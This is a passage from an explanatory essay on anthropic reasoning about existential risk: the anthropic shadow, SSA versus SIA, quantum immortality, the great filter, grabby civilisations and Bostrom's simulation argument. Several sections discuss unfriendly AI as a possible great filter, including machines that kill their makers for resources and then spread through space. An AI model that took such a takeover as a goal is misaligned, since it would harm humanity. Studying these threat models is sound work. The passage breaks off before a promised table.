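The anthropic shadow affects our estimate of a hazard only if the hazard could have destroyed us or our ancestors, its frequency is uncertain, and we estimate that frequency mainly from the Earth's own record. The shadow matters less for supernovae, because astronomers can count them in other galaxies. Superintelligence has never arrived on Earth, so there is no record of it for the shadow to distort. Our ancestors were just as likely to survive asteroids whether superintelligence is deadly or harmless, so by Bayes' rule their survival doesn't change the probability of either. People can lower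 their estimate of the risk from volcanoes after each quiet century, but they can't learn about the arrival of superintelligence this way because it happens only once.

Nuclear war is a human-made hazard with a record of near misses. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* models a world that moves at random between levels of international tension and loses all its observers if war breaks out. In the worlds that survive, moves towards peace have been more common than the true odds would suggest. Sandberg therefore thinks this record may make nuclear war look less likely than it is.

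### The step that critics dispute

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the figure of 1/11 but not the conclusion. That calculation takes the risk as known and works out what survivors will find, whereas we know what we have found and want to work out the risk. We also know that life has survived, which is itself evidence that the risk is low.

Suppose life on a planet has survived for ten periods of a million years each, with one eruption in that time. As before, life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The people there want to know whether the risk of an eruption is 10% or 50% per period.

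| What they know | Chance if the risk is 10% | Chance if the risk is 50% | Which risk it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived ten periods | 38.9% | 0.253% | 10%, by 154 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 9.9% | 38.6% | 50%, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 3.87% | 0.098% | 10%, by 40 to 1 |

The middle row is the anthropic shadow. It favours the higher risk, but the top row more than makes up for it. The final odds of 40 to 1 are the same as if you were deciding whether a coin's chance of heads was 10% or 50% after it landed heads once in ten tosses. So these people can treat their record like any other set of observations. Thomas compares leaving out the top row to trusting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

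A defender of the anthropic shadow may object that the top row isn't evidence, because nobody could have observed the extinction of life on their own planet. Thomas disputes this step by imagining Jill, a Martian whose species is in no danger, and Jack, who lives on Earth. Jill could have looked at the Earth and found it dead, so she learns something about the risk there by finding it alive. Jack knows everything Jill knows about the Earth's history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how that could bear on the frequency of eruptions.

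Crisford gives a more practical reply in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. You choose at random between two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You point it at your head, pull the trigger and survive. If you learned nothing from surviving about which gun you had, you would be happy to swap guns before a second round. But players who swap have to use the dangerous gun once, so only about one in 1,000 of them survives both rounds, compared with about half of those who keep the same gun.

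Even if the shadow is real, we can still learn something about disasters that nobody survives. Max Tegmark and Bostrom considered events that would destroy whole regions of space. If these were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so Tegmark and Bostrom were 95% confident that such events happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas also counts our survival as evidence, which raises the figure to 4.5 billion years under the same method.

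### Whether SSA or SIA brings the shadow back

In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023), Jessica Taylor applies both rules to the Cold War. She supposes that it had either a 99% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that the two were equally likely beforehand. A billion people live before it, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. You find yourself living after it.

In every world that is still possible, humanity survived and two billion people live in total. Humanity had a 1% chance of surviving in the dangerous case and a 90% chance in the safer one. Because the population is the same in all the remaining worlds, SSA and SIA both give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the safer case.

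The rules can disagree if a lower risk also means a longer future, but that disagreement comes from the doomsday argument, not from disasters missing from the record.

Crisford did find one way to preserve the anthropic shadow. There must be a very large number of inhabited planets, and the reference class must include only observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. Some such observers would exist however high the risk was, and all of them would live on planets where life had survived, so our survival would no longer be evidence about the risk. But it isn't clear what "the same point" means for aliens. It might be the time since their planet formed, since life began there, or since they learned to speak. The argument is also weak by Bostrom's standard because it depends on one particular reference class.

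If the anthropic shadow isn't real, surviving earlier dangers could be slightly encouraging about superintelligence, provided that the same human qualities matter in both cases. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and that the Cold War and superintelligence each have a 10% chance of killing a careful species and a 50% chance of killing a reckless one. Before the Cold War, we would estimate the risk from superintelligence at 30%. Surviving the Cold War raises the probability that we are careful to 64%, which lowers the estimate to 24%. If the risk depends on the machines' goals and not on human caution, surviving the Cold War doesn't lower it.

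### Whether survivors should expect a fragile world

Alexey Turchin accepts the anthropic shadow, and also thinks survivors probably live in a world where a catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could set it off. He worries most about the climate, which might tip into a deadly greenhouse state after much less warming than the past record suggests.

Turchin compares the Earth to a car that has run for 300,000 miles. If only one car in 1,000 lasts that long, the number still running must have halved about ten times, or once every 30,000 miles, so this car has an even chance of running for another 30,000. If only one in a million lasts that long, the number has halved about twenty times, or once every 15,000 miles. So even if our survival took a thousand times more luck, our life expectancy would only be halved, and Turchin thinks life on Earth probably still has millions of years.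 But he worries that the Earth, like an old car, may break down if somebody puts it under unusual strain.

Something that has survived by luck is fragile only if the dangers damaged it or it was close to breaking all along. A soldier whom every bullet missed is as healthy as one nobody shot at. Whether either condition is true of the Earth's climate is a question for climate scientists.

Long survival is also evidence against fragility. Suppose that every hundred million years, life dies out on 1% of robust planets and 20% of fragile ones. After four billion years, 67% of the robust planets still have life but only 0.013% of the fragile ones do, so survival favours a robust planet by about 5,000 to one. Turchin replies that perhaps every habitable planet needs a lot of luck to keep its life. If so, there are no robust planets for the evidence to favour. But he would need to show this from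 facts about planets, not from our survival.

He is right that a long record of survival is little comfort when the danger is new. Nothing in the Earth's past tested how biological people would cope with machines far more capable than themselves. That would be true even if our ancestors had never been in danger, so it is a reason for caution but not evidence that we have been lucky.

### Expecting to survive because nobody observes their own death

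Other people draw an optimistic conclusion from the fact that we can only observe our own survival. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the world. Believers in "quantum immortality" infer that you will always find yourself in a branch where you are alive. If they are right, you can expect to survive anything, including the arrival of superintelligence.

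Miller and Turchin test this idea with a thought experiment. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of pi, which you don't know. While you sleep, a machine tosses seven quantum coins and kills you unless your guess was right or all seven land heads. You have a 1/10 chance of guessing correctly and a 1/128 chance of getting seven heads.

Suppose you wake up. Your chance of surviving was

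1/10 + 9/10 × 1/128 ≈ 10.7%,

so the probability that your guess was right is now 0.1 / 0.107, or about 93%. But if you were certain the night before that you would wake up, it seems you should already have been 93% confident of your guess. You would have learned a digit of pi by arranging to be killed if you were wrong.

Miller and Turchin also describe a way to avoid this result. Your guess is either right in every branch or wrong in every branch, and it has a 90% chance of being wrong. If you are sure to survive even when it is wrong, the coins must then land so that you live, so when you wake up you should still give your guess only a 10% chance of being right. They find both answers strange, and consider giving up on probabilities in such cases.

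The puzzle depends on being certain that you will wake up. Imagine 1,280 people who each do the experiment with their own unknown digit. On average, 128 guess correctly, and nine of the other 1,152 get seven heads. Of the 137 who wake up, 93.4% guessed correctly. Every survivor remembers surviving, however deadly the experiment is, but the chance of surviving this one is only 10.7%. Before going to sleep, nobody knows whether they will be among the 137, so they should give their guess a probability of 10.7% × 93.4%, which is 10%.

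Even if the many-worlds interpretation is true, anyone who guessed wrong dies in 127 of every 128 branches, and their friends find the body in the morning. The friends' view, rather than the sleeper's, is the better guide to what happens to biological people in most branches. Quantum immortality also wouldn't guarantee the species a future, because a single surviving observer might be an upload or the last person alive.

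Miller and Turchin apply the same figures to AI, with a 10% chance that superintelligence is harmless and, if it isn't, a 1/128 chance that extraordinary luck saves us. If people survive, historians should conclude that the danger was probably never real. We can't conclude that now, because we don't yet know whether people will survive.

Some writers look for signs of future survival in present events. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, Karlin (2025) finds one in a coming disaster that delays AI without killing everybody, such as a war over Taiwan that destroys the main supply of advanced chips. He argues that worlds which survive contain far more observer-moments, so we probably live in one of them. One reader of the essay calls this belief in magic under a new name. Under SSSA, the fact that we live so early is also evidence against a vast future, unless its inhabitants simulate huge numbers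 of moments like ours.

Suppose that such a war has a 10% chance of happening and would save everybody, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving without it. Of 1,000 worlds like this, 100 have the war and survive, and 90 of the other 900 survive without it. About 53% of the surviving worlds would have a war in their past, compared with 10% of all the worlds.

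## What does the silent sky say about civilisations that pass a singularity?

No singularity has happened on Earth, but billions of years ago civilisations on other planets may have gone through one. If machines usually spread between the stars afterwards, we might expect to see signs of their work, but astronomers have found none. Hanson (1998) argues in *The Great Filter* that this absence is evidence about our own future.

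### The great filter

Hanson bases his expectations on how life has behaved on Earth. Species and peoples have moved into nearly every place they could use, and a few individuals are enough to start a new population. He expects the same from a civilisation that can cross space, even if most of its members prefer to stay home, because the colonists will multiply. He thinks that within a few centuries people might build machine minds that weigh less than a kilogram, travel between stars and copy themselves. To get matter and energy, colonists would enclose stars or take them apart, and other civilisations could see these changes.

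Every star and galaxy we have studied looks natural. Hanson lists nine stages on the way from dead matter to a colonised universe: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our current stage, and an explosion of colonies. Apparently none of the billion trillion or so stars whose light could have reached us has produced a civilisation that got to the ninth stage, so at least one of the steps must be very improbable. The great filter is the step or steps that stop most dead matter from becoming a civilisation visible across space.

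If the improbable step was the origin of the first cell, our ancestors passed it long ago, and the silence is no reason to worry. If all the early steps were easy, many civilisations have reached our stage and almost none has got much further. Hanson therefore thinks finding alien life would probably be bad news, although useful to know.

The silence alone doesn't show where the filter is. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites work by Anders Sandberg and colleagues, who suggest that estimates of how often life begins could be wrong by more than 200 orders of magnitude. Life could easily be so rare that we are alone in the visible universe. Someone who already thinks we are probably alone won't be surprised by an empty sky, and has little reason to become more afraid of the steps ahead.

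### Why SIA favours a filter ahead of us

Grace (2010) argues in *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead* that SIA gives us a reason to expect a late filter. Suppose a region has a billion planets with the right chemistry for life, and one of them will eventually produce a civilisation that spreads, whether the filter is early or late. Suppose also that 100 planets reach our stage if the filter is early, and a million do if it is late.

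| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that reach our stage | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Civilisations that go on to spread | 1 | 1 |
| Prior probability | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | 0.01% | 99.99% |

If all these civilisations have similar populations, a late filter gives 10,000 times as many people in our position, so SIA multiplies the odds of a late filter by 10,000. Someone who began with odds of nine to one in favour of an early filter would end up with odds of about 1,100 to one in favour of a late one. The chance that our own civilisation will spread falls from about 0.5% to two in a million.

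Grace's example has three planets and three stages of life, of which ours is the second. The filter may come before the first stage, between the first and second, or after ours. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two cases and all three do in the third, so the probability of a late filter rises from a third to three fifths. She notes that a realistic number of planets would make the shift enormous.

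SIA blocks the doomsday argument because every future for humanity contains one 60 billionth human. Here the hypotheses differ in how many people are in our position, so SIA favours the ones with more such people. Neal's rule, FNC, favours them too, because somebody is more likely to have exactly your memories if there are a million civilisations than if there are a hundred.

The result under SSA depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people at our stage, both hypotheses stay at 50%. If it also contains the members of the civilisation that spreads, SSA favours the world where people at our stage are a larger share of the total, as *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains. If 100 billion people live in each civilisation at our stage and 10²⁰ in the one that spreads, people at our stage are one in ten million of all observers with an early filter and one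 in a thousand with a late one. This again favours a late filter by about 10,000 to one. If the civilisation that spreads has only 10¹³ members, the odds are two to one. Grace later compared three rules in a thesis, whose abstract is reprinted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015). She found that all three can raise our estimate of the risk of extinction, though under SSA the result changes with the numbers.

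However, a late filter only has to stop civilisations from spreading visibly. It could do that without killing anybody, and people who never leave their own solar system could live there for a very long time.

Critics who reject SIA because of the presumptuous philosopher will reject this argument too, since it depends on the same multiplication. *SIA won't doom you* objects instead that arguments about the filter depend on time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and an empty sky is evidence only about civilisations that have had time to spread. If life everywhere reached our stage at about the same time, a million civilisations could exist and none would have spread far yet. SIA would favour that possibility as strongly as a late filter.

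Within one galaxy, this requires a remarkable coincidence. At a tenth of the speed of light, machines could cross the Milky Way in about a million years, so almost all of its civilisations would have to reach our stage within about a million years of one another, after billions of years of evolution. Galaxies are much further apart, so civilisations in different galaxies could reach our stage at more widely separated times.

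### Could a machine takeover be the filter?

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes Bostrom's two conditions for a technology to be the great filter. Almost every sufficiently advanced civilisation must discover the technology, and the discovery must nearly always lead to disaster. Superintelligent machines could meet the first condition if a singularity is a normal stage of development.

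The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI might destroy civilisations before they settle other planets. AI can advance quickly because it depends mostly on computation and can help to improve itself. Settling other planets may take centuries because it means overcoming limits on energy and materials, as well as the effects of space on living bodies. Garrett therefore expects superintelligence to arrive while everybody still lives on one planet. A civilisation with several independent settlements could survive an AI disaster on one of them and learn from it. Without such settlements, he suggests, civilisations last only 100 to 200 years after they begin to send out radio signals.

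He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals we might detect:

N = R × f₁ × n × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f₁ the fraction with planets, and n the number of suitable planets around each of those stars. The other three fractions are the chances that such a planet develops life, that the life becomes intelligent, and that it develops advanced technology. With optimistic values, the factors before L multiply to 0.01 a year, so a lifetime L of 100 to 200 years gives only one or two civilisations at a time, which searches could easily miss.

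This shows that the silence would fit civilisations being short-lived, but it doesn't establish that they are. Garrett notes that biologists prefer much lower probabilities for life and intelligence arising. With those values, N would be tiny even if every civilisation lasted a million years.

His optimistic values also create a problem. A rate of 0.01 a year means one new civilisation in the galaxy every century, or 50 million in the past five billion years. If one in a million of them had left behind machines that spread, 50 waves would have set out by now, and one would have been enough to fill the galaxy.

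The main objection to AI as the filter, made briefly in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly" AI), is that we neither see such machines nor have been wiped out by them. A machine that kills its makers for their resources would presumably try to take the resources of other stars too. In Hanson's terms, the makers' civilisation would still reach the ninth stage, even though they had died. Garrett himself remarks that machines would be especially well suited to space travel, but he allows that a disaster might destroy them along with their makers. To explain the silence, such disasters would have to destroy both nearly every time.

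Several kinds of AI disaster escape the objection:

- The machines die with their makers. For example, AI in weapons systems could turn a crisis into a nuclear war, as Garrett fears, or help someone to make a disease that kills everybody.
- The machines survive but stay at home, because their goals need few resources or because the machine in charge forbids expansion.
- The machines spread without making visible changes, or so fast that they arrive soon after their light does.
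- The machines kill their makers and spread, but this has rarely or never happened before because an early filter makes civilisations rare.

The last of these matters most to anyone worried by Soares's argument. The silence suggests that expanding machines have been rare, but that may be because hardly any civilisations have built superintelligence. It doesn't suggest that civilisations that do build it rarely produce such machines. We could be the first in our part of the universe to get this far, and we could still be about to build something that kills us.

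Biotechnology could meet Bostrom's second condition, because an engineered disease could destroy a civilisation and leave nothing to spread through space. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* calculates the risk when a million people can each destroy their civilisation and each has a one in a billion chance per year of doing it. The combined risk is one in a thousand per year, so half of all such civilisations are gone after about 700 years. After 56,000 years only one in 10²⁴ remains, so if every star in the visible universe had started with one such civilisation, about one would be left. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same for thousands of years, but a civilisation could reduce it by settling other stars or letting machines guard its laboratories.

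People who accept Grace's argument should think a superintelligence that takes over the galaxy much less likely, and a war or an epidemic that ends our civilisation more likely. In the example with two filters, only one civilisation spreads on either hypothesis, and under SIA the chance that it will be ours falls to two in a million. This applies whether the machines keep their founders alive or kill them.

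We also can't infer from the silence how expanding machines treat biological people. Machines could enclose distant stars whether they had looked after their founders or killed them, and the results might look the same from Earth.

### Whether we would notice the machines

Machines might be common but hard to see. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that civilisations can be detected only for a short time before they switch to technology that we don't know how to look for. If α is the rate at which their technology grows, and K_max / K_min is how much it improves between becoming detectable and becoming undetectable, the window lasts

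τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max / K_min).

Garrett assumes a millionfold improvement, which takes about 20 doublings. The window is therefore about 20 times as long as one doubling:

| Time for technology to double | Detection window |
|---|---|
| 100 years | about 2,000 years |
| 25 years | about 500 years |
| 5 years | about 100 years |
| 1 year | about 20 years |

He expects the shortest windows in post-biological civilisations, where machines redesign themselves. Something similar is already happening on Earth, where billions of weak mobile transmitters have largely replaced a few powerful broadcasting stations in less than 50 years.

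This second paper uses the same version of the Drake equation as the first, with τ in place of L. A window of 100 to 200 years again gives one or two detectable civilisations. In 2024 Garrett suggested that civilisations last only that long, but in 2025 suggested that they may last long after we can no longer detect them. These explanations describe nearly opposite fates for the civilisations, but fit the silence equally well.

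The idea that civilisations send radio signals for only a short time explains the lack of signals better than the lack of visible engineering. Garrett grants that a structure around a star could give off detectable heat for millions of years, and that a civilisation might build a beacon that outlasts the civilisation itself. The idea also doesn't explain why no machines have come here to use the Sun.

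Civilisations that pass a singularity may have no wish to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses Popov's proposal that AI would give up expansion once it had lost the human desire for prestige. The paper replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that wants to preserve knowledge, protect life or watch rare living planets has a reason to send out probes and archives, but it can do so quietly. The galaxy could then contain many machines and still look natural.

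Hanson argues that competition would make it hard for a civilisation to leave most stars alone. If some groups use the stars and others don't, the groups that use them will grow, and guarding untouched stars against them takes resources. But he expects this only where members of a society are free to act on different views. A single machine that controlled its whole civilisation from the start could prevent such competition within it. This would explain the silence only if nearly every civilisation ended up under such a machine, and each machine kept control of probes many light years away.

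### Civilisations that fill the universe

Expanding civilisations may instead be common in the universe as a whole but still out of our sight. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand in all directions at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until they meet one another. In the model, they could be biological or run by machines.

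Hanson's 1998 paper uses locks to explain the idea that evolution had to get through several "hard steps", each of which normally takes far longer than a planet remains habitable. A burglar has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials, so the easiest takes 36 seconds on average and the hardest 100 hours. He almost always fails, but when he succeeds, the three hardest locks take about 12, 14 and 14 minutes on average, and he has about 14 minutes left. So the time a hard step took doesn't show how hard it was, but the spacing between steps gives a clue to how many there were.

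With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. If there are six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If life can evolve around those stars, most civilisations should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% would arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

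We seem to have appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history. One proposed explanation is a deadline. Once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, nobody new can evolve under an empty sky, so everyone who does must appear early.

The model has three parameters:

| Parameter | Evidence used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time (the power n) | Timing of the main steps in life's history on Earth | about 6, and plausibly 3 to 12 |
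| How often such civilisations arise | Our date, treated as a random sample of the dates when they begin | known to within about a factor of two |
| How fast they expand | No alien regions visible in our sky | more than half the speed of light |

Hanson and colleagues estimate the power from two periods within a total habitable window of about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. With e hard steps, each period should average 5.4 / (e + 1) billion years. The time left gives an estimate of 3.9 steps and the time before life gives 12.5, so the middle estimate of six is rough. The power for a whole galaxy can also differ from the number of steps on one planet.

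We are not grabby and may never be, but Hanson and colleagues say the date when our descendants might start expanding is a fair sample even if those descendants stay at home. They compare using this date to guessing how high you could jump on an unfamiliar planet. You can learn something about the planet's gravity from the guess even if you never jump.

The estimate of their speed comes from a selection effect. If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilisation that starts a billion light years away and spreads at half the speed of light is visible here for a billion years before it arrives. At 99% of the speed of light, it is visible for only about ten million years. Slow civilisations would cover large parts of many skies, probably including ours. Fast ones would take the planets of most observers soon after becoming visible, so the observers who remain would normally see an empty sky.

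By these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand, they might meet a grabby civilisation in 200 million to two billion years.

### What this means for biological life elsewhere

In this model, biological civilisations that evolve independently arise mostly in the early universe. Planets around small stars could go on producing them for trillions of years, but grabby civilisations occupy those regions first. New civilisations can still arise inside an occupied region, but the model leaves them out of the calculation because they could see that they were not alone. The deadline therefore applies only to civilisations that evolve without seeing others, and biological life could continue after it wherever the occupiers permitted.

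Whether they would permit it is the question Soares and Christiano argued about, except that a habitable planet where nothing has evolved yet has nobody to ask for mercy, as people could if machines were deciding whether to spare the Earth. Leaving the planet's star untouched for a trillion years would also mean giving up all the fuel in that star, which is far more than the small fraction of sunlight that reaches the Earth.

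The model also has consequences for quieter civilisations, which never expand or don't last. For every grabby civilisation there may be R quiet ones, so 1/R is the chance that a quiet one becomes grabby. Since the model fixes the number of grabby civilisations, R determines how many quiet ones to expect. With a power of six, and quiet civilisations that last a million years each, we should expect one to be

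- active where its light could now be reaching us only if R is above about 1,000;
- somewhere in the galaxy's past only if R is above about 10,000;
- active in the galaxy now only if R is above about ten million.

A co-author of the paper ran a Twitter poll in which the median answer implied an R of about 2.5 for humanity, or a 40% chance of becoming grabby. If that is typical, the chance that our galaxy has ever had another civilisation is no more than about one in 4,000. We can expect to find neighbours here only if civilisations like ours almost never go on to expand. Hanson and colleagues add that SIA favours each value of R in proportion to its size, so Grace's argument also applies in their model.

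### Weak points in the model

The puzzle it solves depends on small stars having planets where complex life can evolve. Many astronomers doubt this, because such planets often keep one side permanently facing the star and are hit by violent flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that life might take many routes, some in oceans where these problems matter less. If the power is six and no planet is habitable for more than ten billion years, we would be among the first 10.6% of civilisations, which is only mildly surprising and is poor evidence for aliens that control half the universe.

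Our early date is also puzzling only if we expect our civilisation to arise at a typical time. Without grabby civilisations, fewer than 1% of civilisations might appear as early as ours, while with them our date is ordinary. Treating our civilisation as a random sample of all civilisations therefore gives odds of at least 50 to one in favour of a deadline. Under SIA, only people in our position count. If life begins equally often in both cases, grabby civilisations leave roughly half as many people looking at an empty sky today, because they have already taken the other half of the space. Our early date is then slight evidence against grabby civilisations, by about two to one.

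The choice of sample also matters because, if each grabby civilisation fills a million galaxies with observers, nearly all observers live in one. SSA then leads us to expect that we do too, and we don't, which is the conflict Olum identified. Hanson and colleagues avoid it by comparing the dates when civilisations begin rather than the numbers of people in them. That may be sensible, but it is a choice of reference class, and the earliness argument depends on it.

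Finally, real civilisations may not behave as uniformly as the model assumes, and Hanson and colleagues describe it as probably oversimplified. If civilisations often collapsed after a few million years, space would become free again and the deadline would weaken. If they changed their surroundings only slightly, we might already be looking at them without knowing it, and we could infer nothing about how fast they expand from the absence of obvious alien regions. Hanson and colleagues consider this second possibility and suggest searching for faint circular borders across the sky.

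### Contact instead of conquest

In *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future*, the biologist David Haussler (2016) starts from the same observation that we are early but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He considers only the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda. He cites an estimate that 99.9% of its capacity to produce life is still to come. Even if very small stars are unsuitable and explosions prevented intelligent life until two billion years ago, we are still within the first 0.33%. This raises the question of why we find ourselves wondering so early whether we are alone.

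Haussler's answer is that later species won't have to wonder. He compares two theories:

- Under early contact, civilisations soon form a lasting network, and new species hear from it before they become curious.
- Under late or no contact, new species go on wondering alone for at least the first half of the life-producing era.

He divides that half into 100 equal intervals, measured by the energy available for life. We are in the first. With early contact, everyone who wonders alone is in that interval, so we had a 100% chance of being there. Without early contact, wonderers are spread across all 100 intervals, and the chance is about 1%. Our position therefore multiplies the odds of early contact by about 100. Somebody who had given early contact one chance in 101 would now give it an even chance.

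Haussler says the result is no reason to relax about our own survival. Many species, possibly including ours, might destroy themselves before the network forms. Our early date is equally likely whether self-destruction is common or rare, so we can't use it to infer which is true.

Grabby civilisations could also keep later species from wondering whether they are alone, by occupying every planet before anyone evolved there. In Haussler's future, biological species keep appearing for hundreds of billions of years, and each is contacted. In the grabby future, they may never appear. The evidence doesn't distinguish between the two, because in neither does any later species wonder whether it is alone. Haussler also admits that his argument doesn't show whether the communication would be hostile or benign.

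The argument has the same structure as the doomsday argument, with lonely species in place of human births. Later wonderers count against any theory that includes them. Under SIA, the two theories have equal odds if they put equally many wonderers in the first interval, and our earliness is no evidence for contact. Haussler thinks the result holds for many reference classes, but all of them must include observers on other planets in the distant future. He also accepts that a factor of 100 is far short of scientific proof, and that we might be a fluke.

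### How common the other civilisations are

Under SIA, our existence suggests that civilisations are common, while the silence suggests that expanding ones can't be too common. Lukas Finnveden combined the two. To illustrate his method, consider three hypotheses about the average number of expanding civilisations that could have reached us by now. If the average is x, the chance that there are none is e⁻ˣ. SIA then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by x, assuming that the number of civilisations like ours is proportional to x.

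| Average number able to reach us | Chance that none did | Probability given the silence | Probability given the silence, under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 73% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 97.4% |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | almost zero | almost zero |

If all the candidate universes have equal priors, the silence alone favours the universe with the fewest civilisations. With the self-indication assumption (SIA) added, the most likely universe has about as many civilisations as it can without making the silence too surprising.

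Finnveden did this with a wide range of values for how often life begins, becomes intelligent and expands, then simulated civilisations spreading at 80% of the speed of light. Under SIA, by the time probes from Earth arrive, other civilisations will on average have already colonised 95% of the space the probes could reach. If we never left Earth, other civilisations would eventually take about two thirds of the remaining 5%, and the rest would stay empty. When he changed his assumptions, the two-thirds figure stayed between about 50% and 80%.

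Under SSA, as Finnveden applies it, our existence is no evidence that civilisations are common, because somebody like us would exist in a large enough universe even if life were extremely rare. We should then think it quite likely that nobody else is within reach. Finnveden prefers anthropic decision theory to both SSA and SIA, but someone who uses it and cares about total welfare would make the same choices here as a supporter of SIA.

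Finnveden's results assume that expansion is not extraordinarily unlikely, although he acknowledges that SIA, as Grace showed, strongly favours the opposite. Suppose someone gives a prior of 1% to a universe where nobody ever expands and where civilisations like ours are a million times as common as in the middle row of the table. Under SIA, they would end up more than 99.99% sure that they live in that universe. Finnveden ignores it on practical grounds, because if nobody can expand, nothing we do will affect who fills the rest of space. But that universe is full of biological civilisations, and we can't infer anything from the silence about how long each of them survives on its own planet.

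## Could most human-like observers live after the singularity, in simulations?

The calculations so far assume that people who seem to live before a singularity really do. Nick Bostrom questioned this in his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*. A post-singularity civilisation might run ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of earlier people, detailed enough that the simulated people would have experiences if digital minds can be conscious. They would think the singularity was still to come, but it would already have happened in the world running the simulation.

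### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and that an advanced civilisation would have computing power to spare. Carlsmith, who examines the argument at length, says simulating one person's experience might take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. People have lived a total of about 3.3 trillion years so far, or 10²⁰ seconds, so simulating all their experience would take 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations. Bostrom's estimate is about ten times lower. Bostrom thinks a computer with the mass of a planet could do 10⁴² operations a second. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, it could simulate all of that experience in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

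Given these assumptions, Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true:

- Almost no civilisations at our stage reach technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilisations devote a significant part of their resources to ancestor simulations.
- Almost all observers with human-like experiences live in simulations.

His reason is a formula for S, the fraction of human-like observers who live in simulations. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, q the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, N the average number of simulations each of these runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it matures. Then

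S = pqNH / (pqNH + H) = pqN / (pqN + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in ten matures, one in a hundred of those runs simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then pqN is 1,000, and S is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Because N could be so large, S can be small only if p or q is tiny. If instead only one mature civilisation in ten million ran simulations, S would be about 1%.

Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki pointed out a gap in the formula in 2011. H cancels only if civilisations that run simulations had early populations about as large as the rest. In Carlsmith's example of two civilisations, one has ten early people and later runs 1,000 simulations of ten people each, while the other has a billion early people and runs none. The formula gives 500/501, but the true fraction is about one in 100,000. The gap could matter in practice, because a species that never built superintelligent machines might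 stay at our stage for a very long time and have far more people at that stage than one that did.

### What the argument doesn't show

As Thomas points out in *Simulation Expectation* (2024), Bostrom's argument does not by itself imply that we live in a simulation. That conclusion would follow only if we also had good reason to reject the first two alternatives.

Bostrom uses a principle of indifference to get from the third alternative to a claim about ourselves. If you knew that a fraction x of human-like observers lived in simulations, and nothing about your experiences made you more or less likely to be one of them, your confidence that you live in a simulation should be x. This leaves open how likely x is to be high. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence evenly between the three alternatives. In 2008 he gave the third about 20%, and in more recent interviews he has declined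 to give a number.

### More human experience, but no biological humans

Suppose that machines replace biological people after 200 billion births and then run 1,000 simulations of that whole history. The simulations would contain 200 trillion people, so 99.9% of all human-like observers would live after the singularity. Biological humanity could therefore end soon even if most human experience is still to come.

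If we live in such a simulation, the fate of the original biological people may already be settled. We might be studying the risk of extinction in a copy of a world where humans died out long ago. Many of our ordinary beliefs could still be true. Carlsmith, like Bostrom and Chalmers, allows that a simulated person may truthfully claim to have hands, because in the simulation the word "hands" refers to simulated hands. But we would not be biological observers, because a computer would produce our experiences.

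We would then have to ask why we *seem* biological rather than why we are, because the appearance is all we know for certain. If we add the 200 trillion simulated people to the 10¹⁵ machines of the earlier replacement future, the share of observers who seem biological rises from one in 5,001 to about one in six. Under SSA, our apparent biology is then only weak evidence against a future full of conscious machines.

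Biological people could also live after a singularity without knowing it. Carlsmith credits Chalmers with the point that an advanced civilisation could create unsimulated people with experiences like ours, for instance on planets it had remodelled.

### Simulations and doomsday

Simulated people also complicate the doomsday argument, because someone who seems to be the 60 billionth human may be a copy who came much later. Suppose that three futures are equally likely beforehand. Humanity ends after 200 billion people, or 200 trillion people live and nobody runs simulations, or 200 trillion people live and some of them run 1,000 simulations of the first 200 billion. Counting everybody with human-like experiences gives these results:

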